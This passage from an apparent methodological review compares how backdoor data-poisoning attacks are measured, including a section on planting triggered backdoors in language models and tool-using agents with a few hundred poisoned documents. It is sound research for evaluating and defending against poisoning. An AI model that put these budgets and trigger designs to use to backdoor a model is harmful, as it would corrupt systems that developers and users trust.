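They justify these scenarios by arguing that real attackers differ in what they know, while many earlier attacks assume extensive access to the data and need high poisoning rates. Companies that offer machine learning as an online service typically reveal little about their architectures, data or training settings, so an attack that depends on such details may fail against them. Testing an attack at several levels of knowledge should show how much it depends on each.

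Knowing the target network's architecture made little difference to the attack's success rate. With 5 correctly labeled poisoned CIFAR-10 images and a pattern prepared on a ResNet-34, the success rate was 99.9 percent against another ResNet-34 (A1), and 96.2 and 100 percent against two other architectures (A2). Clean accuracy did not fall in any of the three cases.

The answer about data is less clear, because A3 also changes the labels. With a pattern prepared on CIFAR-100, A3 succeeded against those two other architectures 91.3 and 85.9 percent of the time on CIFAR-10, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 and 1.6 points. The A3 results don't include a poisoning rate, so the count could be 5 or 25. CIFAR-100 is also a convenient choice of outside data, because its images are the same size as CIFAR-10's and come from the same larger collection.

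The table compares the attackers on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Poison count | Labels | Attack success rate | What the attacker knows or has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues, visible trigger | 75 | correct | above 50% for half of the classes | architecture, training procedure, similar data |
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 | correct | 97.36% | target-class examples, public images of other classes |
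| Nguyen and colleagues, Narcissus on hard images | 25 | correct | 89.65% | the same, plus a public network |
| Feng and colleagues, A1 | 5 | correct | 99.9% | architecture, part of the training data |
| Feng and colleagues, A2 | 5 | correct | 96.2% and 100% | part of the training data |
| Feng and colleagues, A3 | up to 25 | wrong | 91.3% and 85.9% | a substitute network, outside data |

Narcissus reduced both the budget and the attacker's knowledge, so greater access does not explain its low rate. ShadowPrint cut the budget further, from 25 images to 5, but gave the attacker more access, because A1 and A2 see part of the victim's training data and not just examples of one class. Feng and colleagues did not show that this access was necessary. To find out, they would have to run A3 with 5 correctly labelled images, or give A2 only the target class.

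Feng and colleagues report clean accuracy with each success rate but not a baseline trigger rate, so the success rates call for caution. A pattern that makes all images look alike may cause a clean network to put them all in one class, and on CIFAR-10 that class would be the attacker's target about one time in ten by chance.

The other is clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. With correct labels and the ResNet-34 pattern, it was between 3.2 and 5.6 points lower than without the attack, even though the attacker had poisoned only 10 or 50 of 100,000 images. Narcissus lowered it by 0.17 points on the same dataset with 50 poisoned images. The drop that Feng and colleagues report was also about the same with 10 images as with 50, which suggests that the poison did not cause it. More likely, they trained the clean and poisoned networks differently, in which case their Tiny ImageNet figures do not measure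 how much the attack lowers clean accuracy.

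## The same one percent on training sets of different sizes

A poisoning rate of 1 percent means 5 poisoned images in a training set of 500, but 500 in a set of 50,000. Two papers can therefore define the rate in the same way and report 1 percent for very different attacks. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) argue in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that the percentage is for this reason a poor basis for comparing attacks. They tested this by holding the rate at 1 percent while making the training set a hundred times larger.

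### One test image per trained network

The experiment was part of a larger benchmark. Schwarzschild and colleagues had found published attacks hard to compare, because each paper used its own networks, training methods and limits on how far an attacker could alter an image. Two papers mostly tested a single pair of classes. Another reported only ten trials on CIFAR-10, so the standard error of its success rate could be as large as 16 percentage points.

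They reran four attacks on CIFAR-10, two of them backdoors. The clean-label backdoor is an early version of the label-consistent attack by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, which makes images harder to recognise before adding a patch. In the hidden-trigger backdoor, the attacker slightly alters pictures of horses, without adding a visible patch, so that a network represents them internally much like trucks with the patch. A network that learns to label those pictures "horse" should then also label a truck with the patch "horse".

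The other two attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, use no trigger. They alter training images so that the network misclassifies one particular test image, which the attacker leaves unchanged.

In each trial, the experimenters randomly picked one of ten trained copies of a network, a test image, a target class and the training images to poison, then trained the victim's network on the poisoned data. A backdoor trial counted as a success if the network assigned the test image, with the trigger added, to the target class. Most results are averages over 100 trials.

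The usual attack success rate is measured on one model, as a share of all triggered test images from other classes. Here, a rate of 92 percent means that 92 percent of the trained networks misclassified their one image. If aⱼ is the usual attack success rate of the network in trial j, the share of successful trials estimates the average of aⱼ but does not measure how much aⱼ varies. A result of 50 percent could mean that every network misclassifies half of all triggered images, or that half of the networks misclassify all of them and the rest misclassify none. An attacker who can make several attempts against one network would much prefer the first case.

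Using one image per network also makes the results less precise. The experimenters could have tested each backdoor by adding its trigger to thousands of test images with little extra work. But an attack without a trigger targets only one test image, so they needed a single-image test to treat all four attacks alike.

### From 5 poisoned images to 500

The table gives the percentage of successful trials for the two backdoors, with a poisoning rate of 1 percent throughout.

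| Poisoned images | Training images | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 500 | 5.9 ± 7.0 | 26 ± 4.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.1 ± 7.1 | 35 ± 4.8 |
| 25 | 2,500 | 2.0 ± 7.1 | 43 ± 5.0 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 9.8 ± 7.0 | 50 ± 5.0 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3.9 ± 7.0 | 55 ± 5.0 |
| 200 | 20,000 | 4.0 ± 7.1 | 56 ± 5.0 |
| 300 | 30,000 | 30 ± 6.5 | 59 ± 4.9 |
| 400 | 40,000 | 68 ± 6.6 | 62 ± 4.9 |
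| 500 | 50,000 | 92 ± 7.1 | 53 ± 5.0 |

The figures after ± are one standard error. When there were very few successes or failures, Schwarzschild and colleagues used the largest possible standard error, which is why so many of them are close to 7. For the 92 percent result, the ordinary formula would give 3.8. The standard errors imply about 50 trials at each size for the clean-label backdoor and 100 for the hidden-trigger one.

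With the poisoning rate fixed at one percent, the clean-label backdoor's success rate rose from 4 to 92 percent between 200 and 500 poisoned images. The hidden-trigger backdoor improved gradually and then levelled off. If the poisoning rate determined success, both columns would be flat apart from noise. The hidden-trigger backdoor's final drop from 62 to 53 percent is only 1.3 standard errors of the difference, so it could easily be chance.

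The clean-label backdoor may not have worked at all with 200 images or fewer. Networks trained on small datasets make many mistakes, and those that put an image in the target class count as successes. In another of the paper's tests, a network trained from scratch on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images was 59.7 percent accurate. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, it would assign about 4.5 percent of images from other classes to any given target class without a trigger.

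With 1 percent of the images poisoned, which of the two attacks without triggers succeeded more often depended on the size of the training set. When 5 of 500 images were poisoned, convex polytope had a success rate of 100 percent and feature collision 46 percent. When 500 of 50,000 were poisoned, convex polytope fell to 26 percent and feature collision rose to 78 percent.

This is strong evidence that a rate measured on one training set does not carry over to another. It is weaker evidence for using the poison count instead, because the count and the size of the training set grew together. Separating their effects would require at least four combinations, such as 50 and 500 poisoned images in training sets of both 5,000 and 50,000. The experiment covers only the two with a poisoning rate of 1 percent.

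The amount of training probably also changed. The network for the clean-label backdoor was trained with 100 passes through its data, in batches of 128 images, and its parameters were updated after each batch. If the number of passes was the same for every training set size, training took about 400 updates with 500 images and 39,100 with 50,000. Some of the rise in attack success could come from the longer training.

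### Equal counts in larger training sets

In that experiment, each attack kept the settings of its original paper. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated it with the same settings for all four attacks. The victim used a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained only its last layer on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images. The attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and could use a 5×5-pixel trigger.

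With these settings, the rise disappeared. The clean-label backdoor succeeded in 1 to 5 percent of trials at every size from 500 to 50,000 images. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate went from 1 percent with 5 poisoned images to 10 percent with 25, then fell to 4 percent with 500. The standard error was 3 percentage points for the 10 percent result and at most 5 for the others.

These flat results do not show that a given poisoning rate has the same effect on training sets of different sizes, because the backdoors hardly worked at any size. A ResNet-18 trained this way on 2,500 images had 80.4 percent accuracy, so ordinary mistakes alone could produce an attack success rate of about 2 percent.

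The attacks without triggers worked well enough to allow a more useful comparison. In a separate test with the same settings, Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the training set at 2,500 images and increased the number of poisoned ones. Together, the two tests show the effect of enlarging the training set while keeping the number of poisoned images the same.

| Poisoned images | Training images | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
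|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,500 | 23% | 24% |
| 50 | 5,000 | 10% | 19% |
| 100 | 2,500 | 59% | 38% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 23% | 19% |
| 250 | 2,500 | 93% | 49% |
| 250 | 25,000 | 14% | 2% |

For these attacks, the number of poisoned images is no better a measure than the poisoning rate. The same 250 poisoned images were far less effective in a training set ten times as large. This may be partly because 250 images made up all of one class in the smaller set but only a tenth of it in the larger one. Another reason is that these attacks must get an unaltered image misclassified. Clean training images that resemble it make this harder, and a larger training set has more of them. Clean images interfere much less with a rare trigger, as the statistical theory of backdoors predicts.

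The benchmark cannot confirm that prediction. With 250 poisoned images, the clean-label backdoor succeeded in 1 percent of trials at both training-set sizes. The hidden-trigger backdoor's success rate fell from 10 to 3 percent, a borderline difference of about two standard errors.

### Settings that mattered more than the budget

Schwarzschild and colleagues also started from the original version of each backdoor attack and changed one setting at a time. The clean-label baseline used 500 poisoned images and a 3×3 patch, and the hidden-trigger baseline used 800 poisoned images and an 8×8 patch. The table gives the percentage of successful trials.

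| Change | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 86 | 69 |
| Normalisation, random crops and flips | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 80 | 18 |
| Colour values changed by at most 8 instead of 16 | 10 | 59 |
| Network pretrained on CIFAR-100 | 2 | 25 |
| 3×3 patch | 86 (baseline) | 20 |
| 5×5 patch | 97 | 33 |
| 8×8 patch | 100 | 69 (baseline) |

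The standard errors of the two baselines are 3.5 and 4.6 points. The clean-label backdoor looks stronger under the original settings but weaker with normalisation (rescaling the pixel values), crops and flips. These preparation steps are routine, so a victim would probably use them without thinking about backdoors.

The fall from 86 to 1 percent is partly due to trigger placement. The benchmark used a single patch in the lower right corner, whereas Turner and colleagues had put one in each corner so that the trigger would survive crops and flips. The result therefore shows that the single-patch version is fragile, but it is weaker evidence about the method in general.

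Halving the permitted change in colour values both left the images easier to recognise and, because the limit also applied to the patch, made the patch fainter during training. The pattern on the patch mattered too. When the experimenters replaced the clean-label backdoor's patch with the other backdoor's pattern, shrunk to the same 3×3 pixels, success fell from 86 to 2 percent.

In the benchmark's test of training from scratch, the attacker poisoned 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images. The clean-label backdoor, which had reached 92 percent success with the same count and rate, now succeeded in 0 to 2 percent of trials, depending on the network. The hidden-trigger backdoor succeeded in 0 to 4 percent. On Tiny ImageNet, with 250 poisoned images among 100,000, neither backdoor succeeded in any of 25 trials, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 11 percent.

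These low figures come from particular attacks from 2018 and 2019 that tightly limited visible changes. Narcissus later reached a high success rate with 25 correctly labelled images, though its limit was twice as loose in training and six times as loose at test time. The methodological point has lasted better than the figures. Comparing attacks at equal budgets means little if one may use a larger patch, a more visible change or a more convenient network.

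### Language models and a near-constant count

The strongest evidence that the poison count matters comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, but 100 were too few.

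Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. An attacker who assumed that the largest model also required 0.0035 percent would have prepared more than 20 times as many documents as it did require.

Souly and colleagues found much the same when they fine-tuned existing models. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch from English to German after a trigger with a success rate above 80 percent, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A curve fitted to their fine-tuning results suggests that the number needed grows very slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size.

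*SilentCall* (2026) tested a backdoor in a language model that can operate software tools, varying the two quantities separately across 161 training runs. No run reached a success rate of 90 percent with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49 percent of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. The number of clean examples varied only fourfold, so this is a much narrower test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues. The clean examples still mattered because they kept the backdoor from activating without its trigger, so the attacker also had to limit the poisoned share to keep the backdoor hidden.

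The number of poisoned examples an attack needs also depends on how the victim trains the model. With 1,000 examples in total, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate they tried and 90 at the lowest. The learning rate sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. Batch size also matters. In *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), the average success rate fell from over 80 percent to under 5 percent when the batch size increased from 1 to 32. The poisoning rate stayed at 0.1 percent and the training set was the same, so neither the rate nor the number of poisoned examples would have predicted the fall.

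### Why images may behave differently

It is plausible that some backdoors in image classifiers need a nearly constant number of poisoned images as the training set grows, but the language-model results do not establish this. The trigger in those experiments was an exact phrase that almost never occurs in clean text. An image trigger may be faint, random cropping may cut it off, and ordinary images may resemble it. In those cases, a larger clean dataset contains more evidence against the backdoor. This problem is worse for clean-label attacks, because the number of clean images in the target class grows too.

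The number of passes over the training data also differs. In the fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the models trained on each example once. Image classifiers often train on each image 100 times or more, so a small number of poisoned images can influence the network many times.

In Souly and colleagues' main comparison, the models also grew along with the data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poison. They partly addressed this by training their two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text, but that is only a fourfold range. People who compare attacks on image classifiers usually keep the network the same.

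There seems to be no recent direct test on image classifiers that keeps the number of poisoned images fixed while adding clean ones. The closest experiment concerns an image generator. *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2024) used 400 poisoned images per trigger, each paired with a text description, and increased the training set from 10,000 to 200,000 images. The poisoning rate for each trigger fell from 4 to 0.2 percent, yet the attacker's intended bias remained well above its level in a clean model. This suggests that dilution did not remove the backdoor, though a generator that learns from image descriptions is very different from a classifier.

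Seddik and Seddik present their theory as a possible explanation for the language-model results, but in their formula success depends on the poisoned share of the training data and the strength of the trigger. With the same poisoned images and 20 times as much clean data, a network that adapts its features would need a trigger about 2.1 times as strong. Souly and colleagues kept the same trigger at every size. The theory therefore explains why dilution might hinder an attacker only a little, but it does not predict that dilution has no effect. The theory paper's experiments with image data cannot settle whether it does, because they all used 10,000 training examples.

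The number of poisoned images and the poisoning rate that work on one dataset can be poor guides to how much poison an attacker needs on another. *Checkerboard* (2026), a clean-label attack, reached a success rate of 74.41 percent on CIFAR-10 with a single poisoned image. On IN-100, which has 100 classes of larger photographs, it reached 88.95 percent with 520 poisoned images and a stronger trigger. If IN-100 has about 1,280 images per class, like the full ImageNet-1K, those 520 images are roughly 0.4 percent of the training set, compared with 0.002 percent for the one CIFAR-10 image.

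### Choosing between the rate and the count

The percentage is simple, and it doesn't distort comparisons when every attack uses the same training set. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, for example, uses training sets of the same size from both its datasets, so readers can compare the results by percentage or by number of poisoned images.

A better argument for the percentage is that it determines how much work it takes to find the poison. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) makes this point about text. Raising the rate from 0.5 to 10 percent increased the attack success rate on a hate-speech dataset from about 0 to 60 percent, but it also made a manual check more likely to reveal the poison. How the reviewer decides when to stop matters, though. If they recognise every poisoned image they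 open, the chance that the attack survives is roughly

- (1 − ρ)ᵐ if they open a fixed number m of random images, where ρ is the poisoning rate
- (1 − φ)ᴹ if they open a fixed share φ of the training set, where M is the poison count

At a poisoning rate of 1 percent, a training set of 500 images contains 5 poisoned images and a set of 50,000 contains 500. A reviewer who opens 100 images has roughly a one in three chance of missing the poison in either set. A reviewer who opens 1 percent of each set has a 95 percent chance of missing it in the smaller set but only a 0.7 percent chance in the larger one. The poisoning rate is the right measure for the first reviewer, while the number of poisoned images is right for the second. The first reviewer is probably more realistic, since few people can check a fixed share of a very large dataset. For that reviewer, adding clean images to the set makes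 the poisoned ones harder to find.

The poisoning rate also seems more relevant to clean accuracy. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted different shares of language models' training text. The loss of ordinary performance grew approximately as a power of the corrupted share, although the exponent changed with model size and training time. These results support using the rate to study damage to the model. They don't show how many examples a backdoor needs, because the experiments used larger shares than backdoor studies do and did not measure backdoor success.

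The number of poisoned images is more useful than the poisoning rate for judging what an attacker has to do, because someone who uploads photographs needs to know how many to make and usually cannot know how many clean images the victim will collect. The number is also safer to rely on when applying results from a small dataset to a large one. If 500 poisoned images work among 50,000, an attacker would not necessarily need 50,000 among 5 million, though 500 might not be enough either.

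To interpret the poisoning rate of a clean-label attack, readers also need to know the size of the target class. Tajalli and colleagues used 5 percent as their higher poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, but 5 percent of the training set is more than a whole class on CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet. They used 0.7 percent on CIFAR-100 and 0.4 percent on Tiny ImageNet. The rate on Tiny ImageNet was less than a tenth of the rate on CIFAR-10, but the attacker poisoned 80 percent of the target class, compared with 50 percent on CIFAR-10.

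Researchers who compare attacks on one dataset can therefore use the poisoning rate if they also state the size of the training set. When the datasets differ in size, they should report the number of poisoned images first, with the rate beside it, and keep the training settings as constant as possible. Alternatively, they can fix the success rate and report the poisoning budget needed to reach it. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) sets each attack's poisoning rate to the minimum that gives a success rate of about 90 percent. Reporting that minimum as a count, for two or three sizes of the same training set, would show how much dilution matters for each attack.

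## BackdoorBench and how results are reported today

A fair comparison of attacks must use the same networks, datasets and training settings for each one. BackdoorBench is a public collection of code and results for making such comparisons. Wu, Chen and colleagues introduced it in *BackdoorBench* (2022) because new attacks and defences were usually compared with only a few earlier methods. A longer paper, also called *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), expanded the collection to 20 attacks and 32 defences.

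### The standard procedure

The user chooses a dataset, a network, an attack and a poisoning rate. The software picks training images at random, adds the trigger, changes the labels if the attack calls for it, and trains the network. It then measures clean accuracy, attack success rate and "robust accuracy", the share of triggered images that the network still classifies correctly. The last two add up to less than 100 percent if some triggered images get a label that is neither correct nor the attacker's. If the user has also chosen a defence, the software applies it and measures all three again.

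The main experiments in the 2024 edition cover

- 12 attacks, each without a defence and against 16 defences
- poisoning rates of 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10 percent
- four networks: PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares)
- four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet

Wu and colleagues report 11,492 of the 15,360 attack-defence pairings in a full grid. Some gaps are unavoidable because a clean-label attack cannot poison 5 percent of CIFAR-100.

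*Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"*, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, gives the settings for the 2022 experiments. The target was always the dataset's first class, which is aeroplanes in CIFAR-10. Most attacks on CIFAR-10 used 100 passes through the data in batches of 128 images, and a single seed fixed all the randomness. Wu and colleagues took each attack's settings from its original paper where possible. Otherwise they looked for values that roughly reproduced the published results, then kept those values for every other dataset and network.

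BackdoorBench argues that tuning each attack for each combination would take too many resources and would favor attacks that need careful tuning. This argument is reasonable, but without tuning, a low score may come from settings that do not suit the dataset. Using a single target class is also a limitation, since Tsipras and colleagues found large differences between target classes.

### CIFAR-10 results without a defence

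The table gives 2022 results for PreAct-ResNet18, which was 93.90 percent accurate when trained without poisoned images. BadNets here adds a white 3×3-pixel patch to the bottom right corner of an image. Blended overlays the Hello Kitty picture that Chen and colleagues used, at 20 percent strength. Both attacks also change the labels of the poisoned images.

| Poisoning rate | Poison count | BadNets clean accuracy | BadNets success rate | Blended clean accuracy | Blended success rate |
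|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 93.61% | 1.23% | 93.80% | 56.11% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 93.76% | 50.06% | 93.68% | 93.30% |
| 1% | 500 | 93.14% | 74.73% | 93.76% | 94.88% |
| 5% | 2,500 | 92.64% | 88.74% | 93.67% | 99.62% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 91.32% | 95.03% | 93.47% | 99.92% |

At a 10 percent poisoning rate, Blended has the high success rate and small drop in accuracy of a strong result, but it poisons too much of the data. BadNets falls short on all three measures. At 1 percent, Blended lowers accuracy by only 0.14 points but falls about four points short of 99 percent success. At 0.1 percent, neither attack comes close, although Blended works on more than half of the images. Blended at 5 percent is the closest to a strong result, but it qualifies only if 5 percent counts as "a few" percent.

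BadNets looks much weaker in BackdoorBench than in other papers. On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 99.87 percent for a patch at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, and Tajalli and colleagues reported 100 percent at 0.3 percent. Wu and colleagues found that their networks learned the patch slowly and suggested that it is too small to survive data augmentation, which would fit a patch that touches the edge of the image. However, the 2022 BackdoorBench paper says that the networks were trained without augmentation, so the cause is not entirely clear.

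Attack success and clean accuracy both depended on the size of the patch. At a poisoning rate of apparently 10 percent, a single white pixel succeeded 64.61 percent of the time and lowered clean accuracy to 88.81 percent. A 5×5 patch succeeded 97.87 percent of the time and left clean accuracy at 93.24 percent. As the statistical theory predicts, the stronger trigger improved both figures. A BackdoorBench score for BadNets therefore applies to one particular patch, and enlarging that patch by two pixels in each dimension would have removed most of the loss in clean accuracy.

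### Where the rankings change

Wu and colleagues also attacked a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet by fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10 with 10 percent of the data poisoned. Fine-tuned without poison, the network reached 96.56 percent accuracy.

| Attack | Trigger | Labels | Clean accuracy | Clean-accuracy cost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | white patch | changed | 94.58% | 1.98 points | 94.11% |
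| Blended | faint picture | changed | 96.47% | 0.09 points | 99.72% |
| SSBA | faint pattern that differs for each image | changed | 96.30% | 0.26 points | 97.58% |
| Input-aware | generated pattern that differs for each image | changed | 92.10% | 4.46 points | 96.28% |
| Label-consistent | patch on images made harder to recognise | correct | 86.87% | 9.69 points | 99.84% |
| SIG | wave pattern | correct | 87.01% | 9.55 points | 92.60% |

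The label-consistent attack has the highest success rate but also reduces clean accuracy the most, probably because every aeroplane in the training set carried the trigger. Both clean-label attacks reduced accuracy about as much as poisoning a whole class did for Tsipras and colleagues' networks. An attacker would avoid this loss by poisoning fewer images, so comparing attacks at a 10 percent poisoning rate is unfair to clean-label ones.

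The choice of network can also change how attacks rank by success rate. Input-aware succeeded more often than BadNets on ViT-B/16, but on PreAct-ResNet18 with the same settings, BadNets had a success rate of 95.03 percent and Input-aware 89.22 percent.

The ranking of SSBA and BadNets also reversed. On PreAct-ResNet18 at a 0.5 percent poisoning rate, BadNets had the higher attack success rate, 50.06 percent to SSBA's 35.67. On ViT-B/16 at 10 percent, SSBA was higher, 97.58 percent to 94.11. The change in network or in poisoning rate could explain the reversal. At 0.1 percent on PreAct-ResNet18, both attacks scored below 2 percent, too low for a useful ranking.

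### Attacks that control training

Eight of the 20 attacks in the 2024 edition, including WaNet, assume that the attacker controls the training process. WaNet's trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, as if it were printed on rubber and stretched a little. A network might learn to respond to any warping, so the attacker also trains it on randomly warped images with correct labels, which teaches it to predict the target class only for the trigger's particular warp.

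BackdoorBench uses two randomly warped images for each triggered one, so at a nominal poisoning rate of 10 percent the attacker alters 30 percent of the images in use. BadNets at the same rate alters only 10 percent.

Someone who controls training can also choose different images to poison in each pass through the data. At a rate of ρ per pass, the chance that a given image carries the trigger at least once in E passes is

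1 − (1 − ρ)ᴱ

If the poisoned images are redrawn at random on each pass through the training data, the share of images that carry the trigger at least once in 100 passes is 9.5 percent at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, 63 percent at 1 percent and almost 100 percent at 10 percent. At a nominal rate of 1 percent on CIFAR-10, an attacker who submits a fixed set can use only 500 poisoned images, while someone who controls training could use more than 31,000 different ones. The greater variety makes it easier for the network to learn that the trigger is what the images have in common.

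Input-aware has a further advantage because it trains the classifier together with a second network that generates a trigger for each image, so the two can adapt to each other. An attacker who only submits data must choose a trigger beforehand, perhaps using a substitute for the victim's network.

The WaNet attacker controls training, so the poisoning rate is a setting they can choose, much like the batch size. For an outsider who submits patched images, as in BadNets, the rate is a real limit. Ranking the two attacks against each other at "1 percent" therefore ignores most of what the WaNet attacker controls. Listing the two kinds of attack separately would be fairer. Alternatively, an experimenter could fix WaNet's altered images before training, count all of them toward the poisoning rate and train in the ordinary way. This would make the rates comparable, but would probably weaken the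 attack.

### Trade-off curves

Even attacks with the same access are hard to compare when each is reported as one success rate and one drop in clean accuracy, because those numbers describe only one of the settings an attacker could choose. *TrojanZoo* plots whole curves for this reason. Suppose one paper reports 95 percent success with a 0.2-point drop in accuracy, and another reports 99 percent with a 1-point drop. The second attack may be better, or its designers may have been willing to sacrifice more accuracy. To find out, a reader would need the first attack's success rate at a 1-point drop, or the second's at a 0.2-point drop.

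The BackdoorBench results for PreAct-ResNet18 give a rough version of such a curve as the poisoning rate varies. If clean accuracy may drop by at most 0.3 points, the highest attack success rate is 50.06 percent for BadNets and 99.62 percent for Blended. Blended also beats BadNets at every larger accuracy loss in the table, so comparing the attacks by a single pair of numbers would have ranked them correctly here.

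A single comparison fails when the curves cross. The same problem arises whether the budget is lost accuracy or poisoned images. As an invented example, suppose that two attacks have the following success rates, in percent, at a poisoning rate of ρ percent:

- Attack A: 95ρ / (ρ + 0.05)
- Attack B: 100ρ² / (ρ² + 0.09)

Attack A works with very little poison but never exceeds 95 percent. Attack B needs more poison and eventually works almost every time.

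| Poisoning rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.5% | 94.1% | 94.5% |
| Attack B | 10.0% | 73.5% | 91.7% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The curves cross at a poisoning rate of 0.9 percent, where both attacks succeed 90 percent of the time. Attack B would look better in a paper that tested only at 10 percent, and attack A in one that tested only at 0.1 percent. Each result would be correct for an attacker who can poison that share of the data. For example, A works better for someone who can insert 50 images into CIFAR-10, while B works better for someone who supplies a twentieth of the dataset.

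*TrojanZoo* replaces the curve with the area beneath it, which again hides the crossing. The area also depends on the scale and range of the horizontal axis. Over poisoning rates from 0.1 to 10 percent, attack B has the higher average on a linear scale, 96.3 percent to 93.0. On a logarithmic scale, which gives the step from 0.1 to 1 percent as much room as the step from 1 to 10, attack A has the higher average, 86.7 percent to 75.0. *TrojanZoo* measures area over accuracy loss instead of poisoning rate, but this still requires choosing the largest loss to include. If an attacker could never accept a loss above 0.5 points, the curve beyond that point shouldn't count.

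### The smallest rate that works

Researchers can also fix the success rate and measure how little poisoned data is needed to reach it. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* did this in December 2025 for a success rate of about 90 percent. This suits a paper on detection because it avoids testing a detector on backdoors that are stronger than an attacker would need, and so perhaps easier to find.

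Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2023) use a related idea in *Mithridates*. They measure a training pipeline's resistance by how many training inputs an attacker would have to compromise before the model learns a backdoor. The pipeline is the whole procedure a developer uses to turn data into a model, so the number describes that procedure more than any one attack. A developer could calculate it for two learning rates or batch sizes and choose the more resistant setting, if accuracy remains acceptable.

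Measuring the minimum poisoning rate needed to reach a given success rate makes some differences between attacks much clearer. In the BackdoorBench results, the success rates of BadNets and Blended are only 11 points apart at 5 percent poison. But Blended passes 90 percent success between 0.1 and 0.5 percent poison, while BadNets passes it between 5 and 10 percent, so BadNets needs more than ten times as many poisoned images. The measure also distinguishes between attacks that all score above 99 percent at the usual poisoning rates, and its result is a poisoning rate, which an attacker has to care about.

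It does not remove the need to choose a threshold. For the two invented attacks, the minimum rates are as follows.

| Required success rate | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06% | 0.3% |
| 80% | 0.27% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 99% | never | 3.0% |

The attacks tie at a threshold of 90 percent but differ almost everywhere else. The choice of threshold is especially important where the curve is flat. Blended's success rate rose only from 93.30 to 94.88 percent when the poisoning rate doubled from 0.5 to 1 percent. Raising the threshold from 93 to 95 percent would therefore move the minimum poisoning rate from below 0.5 percent to above 1 percent.

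The measure also takes a lot of computation, because every change in the poisoning rate requires training a new network. An efficient search starts with a range such as 0.1 to 10 percent, tests its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (1 percent), keeps the half in which success crosses the threshold, and repeats. Five training runs narrow the answer to within about 15 percent. BackdoorBench already uses five runs per attack, one for each of its poisoning rates, but the runs in this search have to happen one after another.

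Most of the extra training is needed because an unlucky run near the threshold can send the search into the wrong half of the range. With five seeds at each step, the search takes 25 runs. Testing 12 attacks on four networks and four datasets would therefore require training 4,800 networks, compared with 960 for one run at each of the five fixed rates. Repetition matters most at low poisoning rates. Wu and colleagues found that the choice of which images to poison affected success much more at 1 percent than at 10 percent.

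A reasonable compromise is to train at a few fixed poisoning rates, as BackdoorBench does, and report the two rates between which the attack success rate passes 90 percent. This gives a range without having to search for the exact poisoning rate.

### What defence papers report

Most defence papers report less than BackdoorBench measures. Of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed, only about one in 20 tested a poisoning rate of 0.5 percent, which is below the usual 1 or 5 percent, while one in ten tested a rate of 20 percent. An outsider might be able to poison 0.5 percent of the training data but could hardly poison 20 percent, so papers tested the less realistic rate about twice as often.

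About 65 percent of papers from AI conferences reported attack success, and about 48 percent reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were 80 and 39 percent. Some of these omissions may be legitimate. For example, a paper about finding poisoned images may report how many it found without training a final network. But a paper that claims to remove a backdoor needs to report both attack success and clean accuracy.

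Many papers also leave out the attack success rate before the defence. Without it, a rate of 5 percent after the defence could mean either that the defence worked or that the attack was never effective. Nearly three quarters of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth on ImageNet-1K.

In Abad and colleagues' own experiments, the attack success rate depended heavily on the dataset. They ran five attacks on four undefended networks, at poisoning rates of 0.5, 1, 5 and 20 percent where the attack allowed it. The table gives the lowest and highest average success rate across the four networks. The averages appear to cover all the poisoning rates tested. AdvDoor uses a computed pixel pattern as its trigger.

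| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9–100% | 97.4–99.3% | 79.7–83.3% |
| Blended | 100% | 37.0–99.5% | 84.7–90.8% |
| WaNet | 54.4–99.9% | 34.2–47.9% | 47.9–68.1% |
| AdvDoor | 2.7–5.9% | 95.8–100% | 0–0.1% |
| Narcissus | 0.1–0.2% | 47.2–84.0% | 0.2–1.7% |

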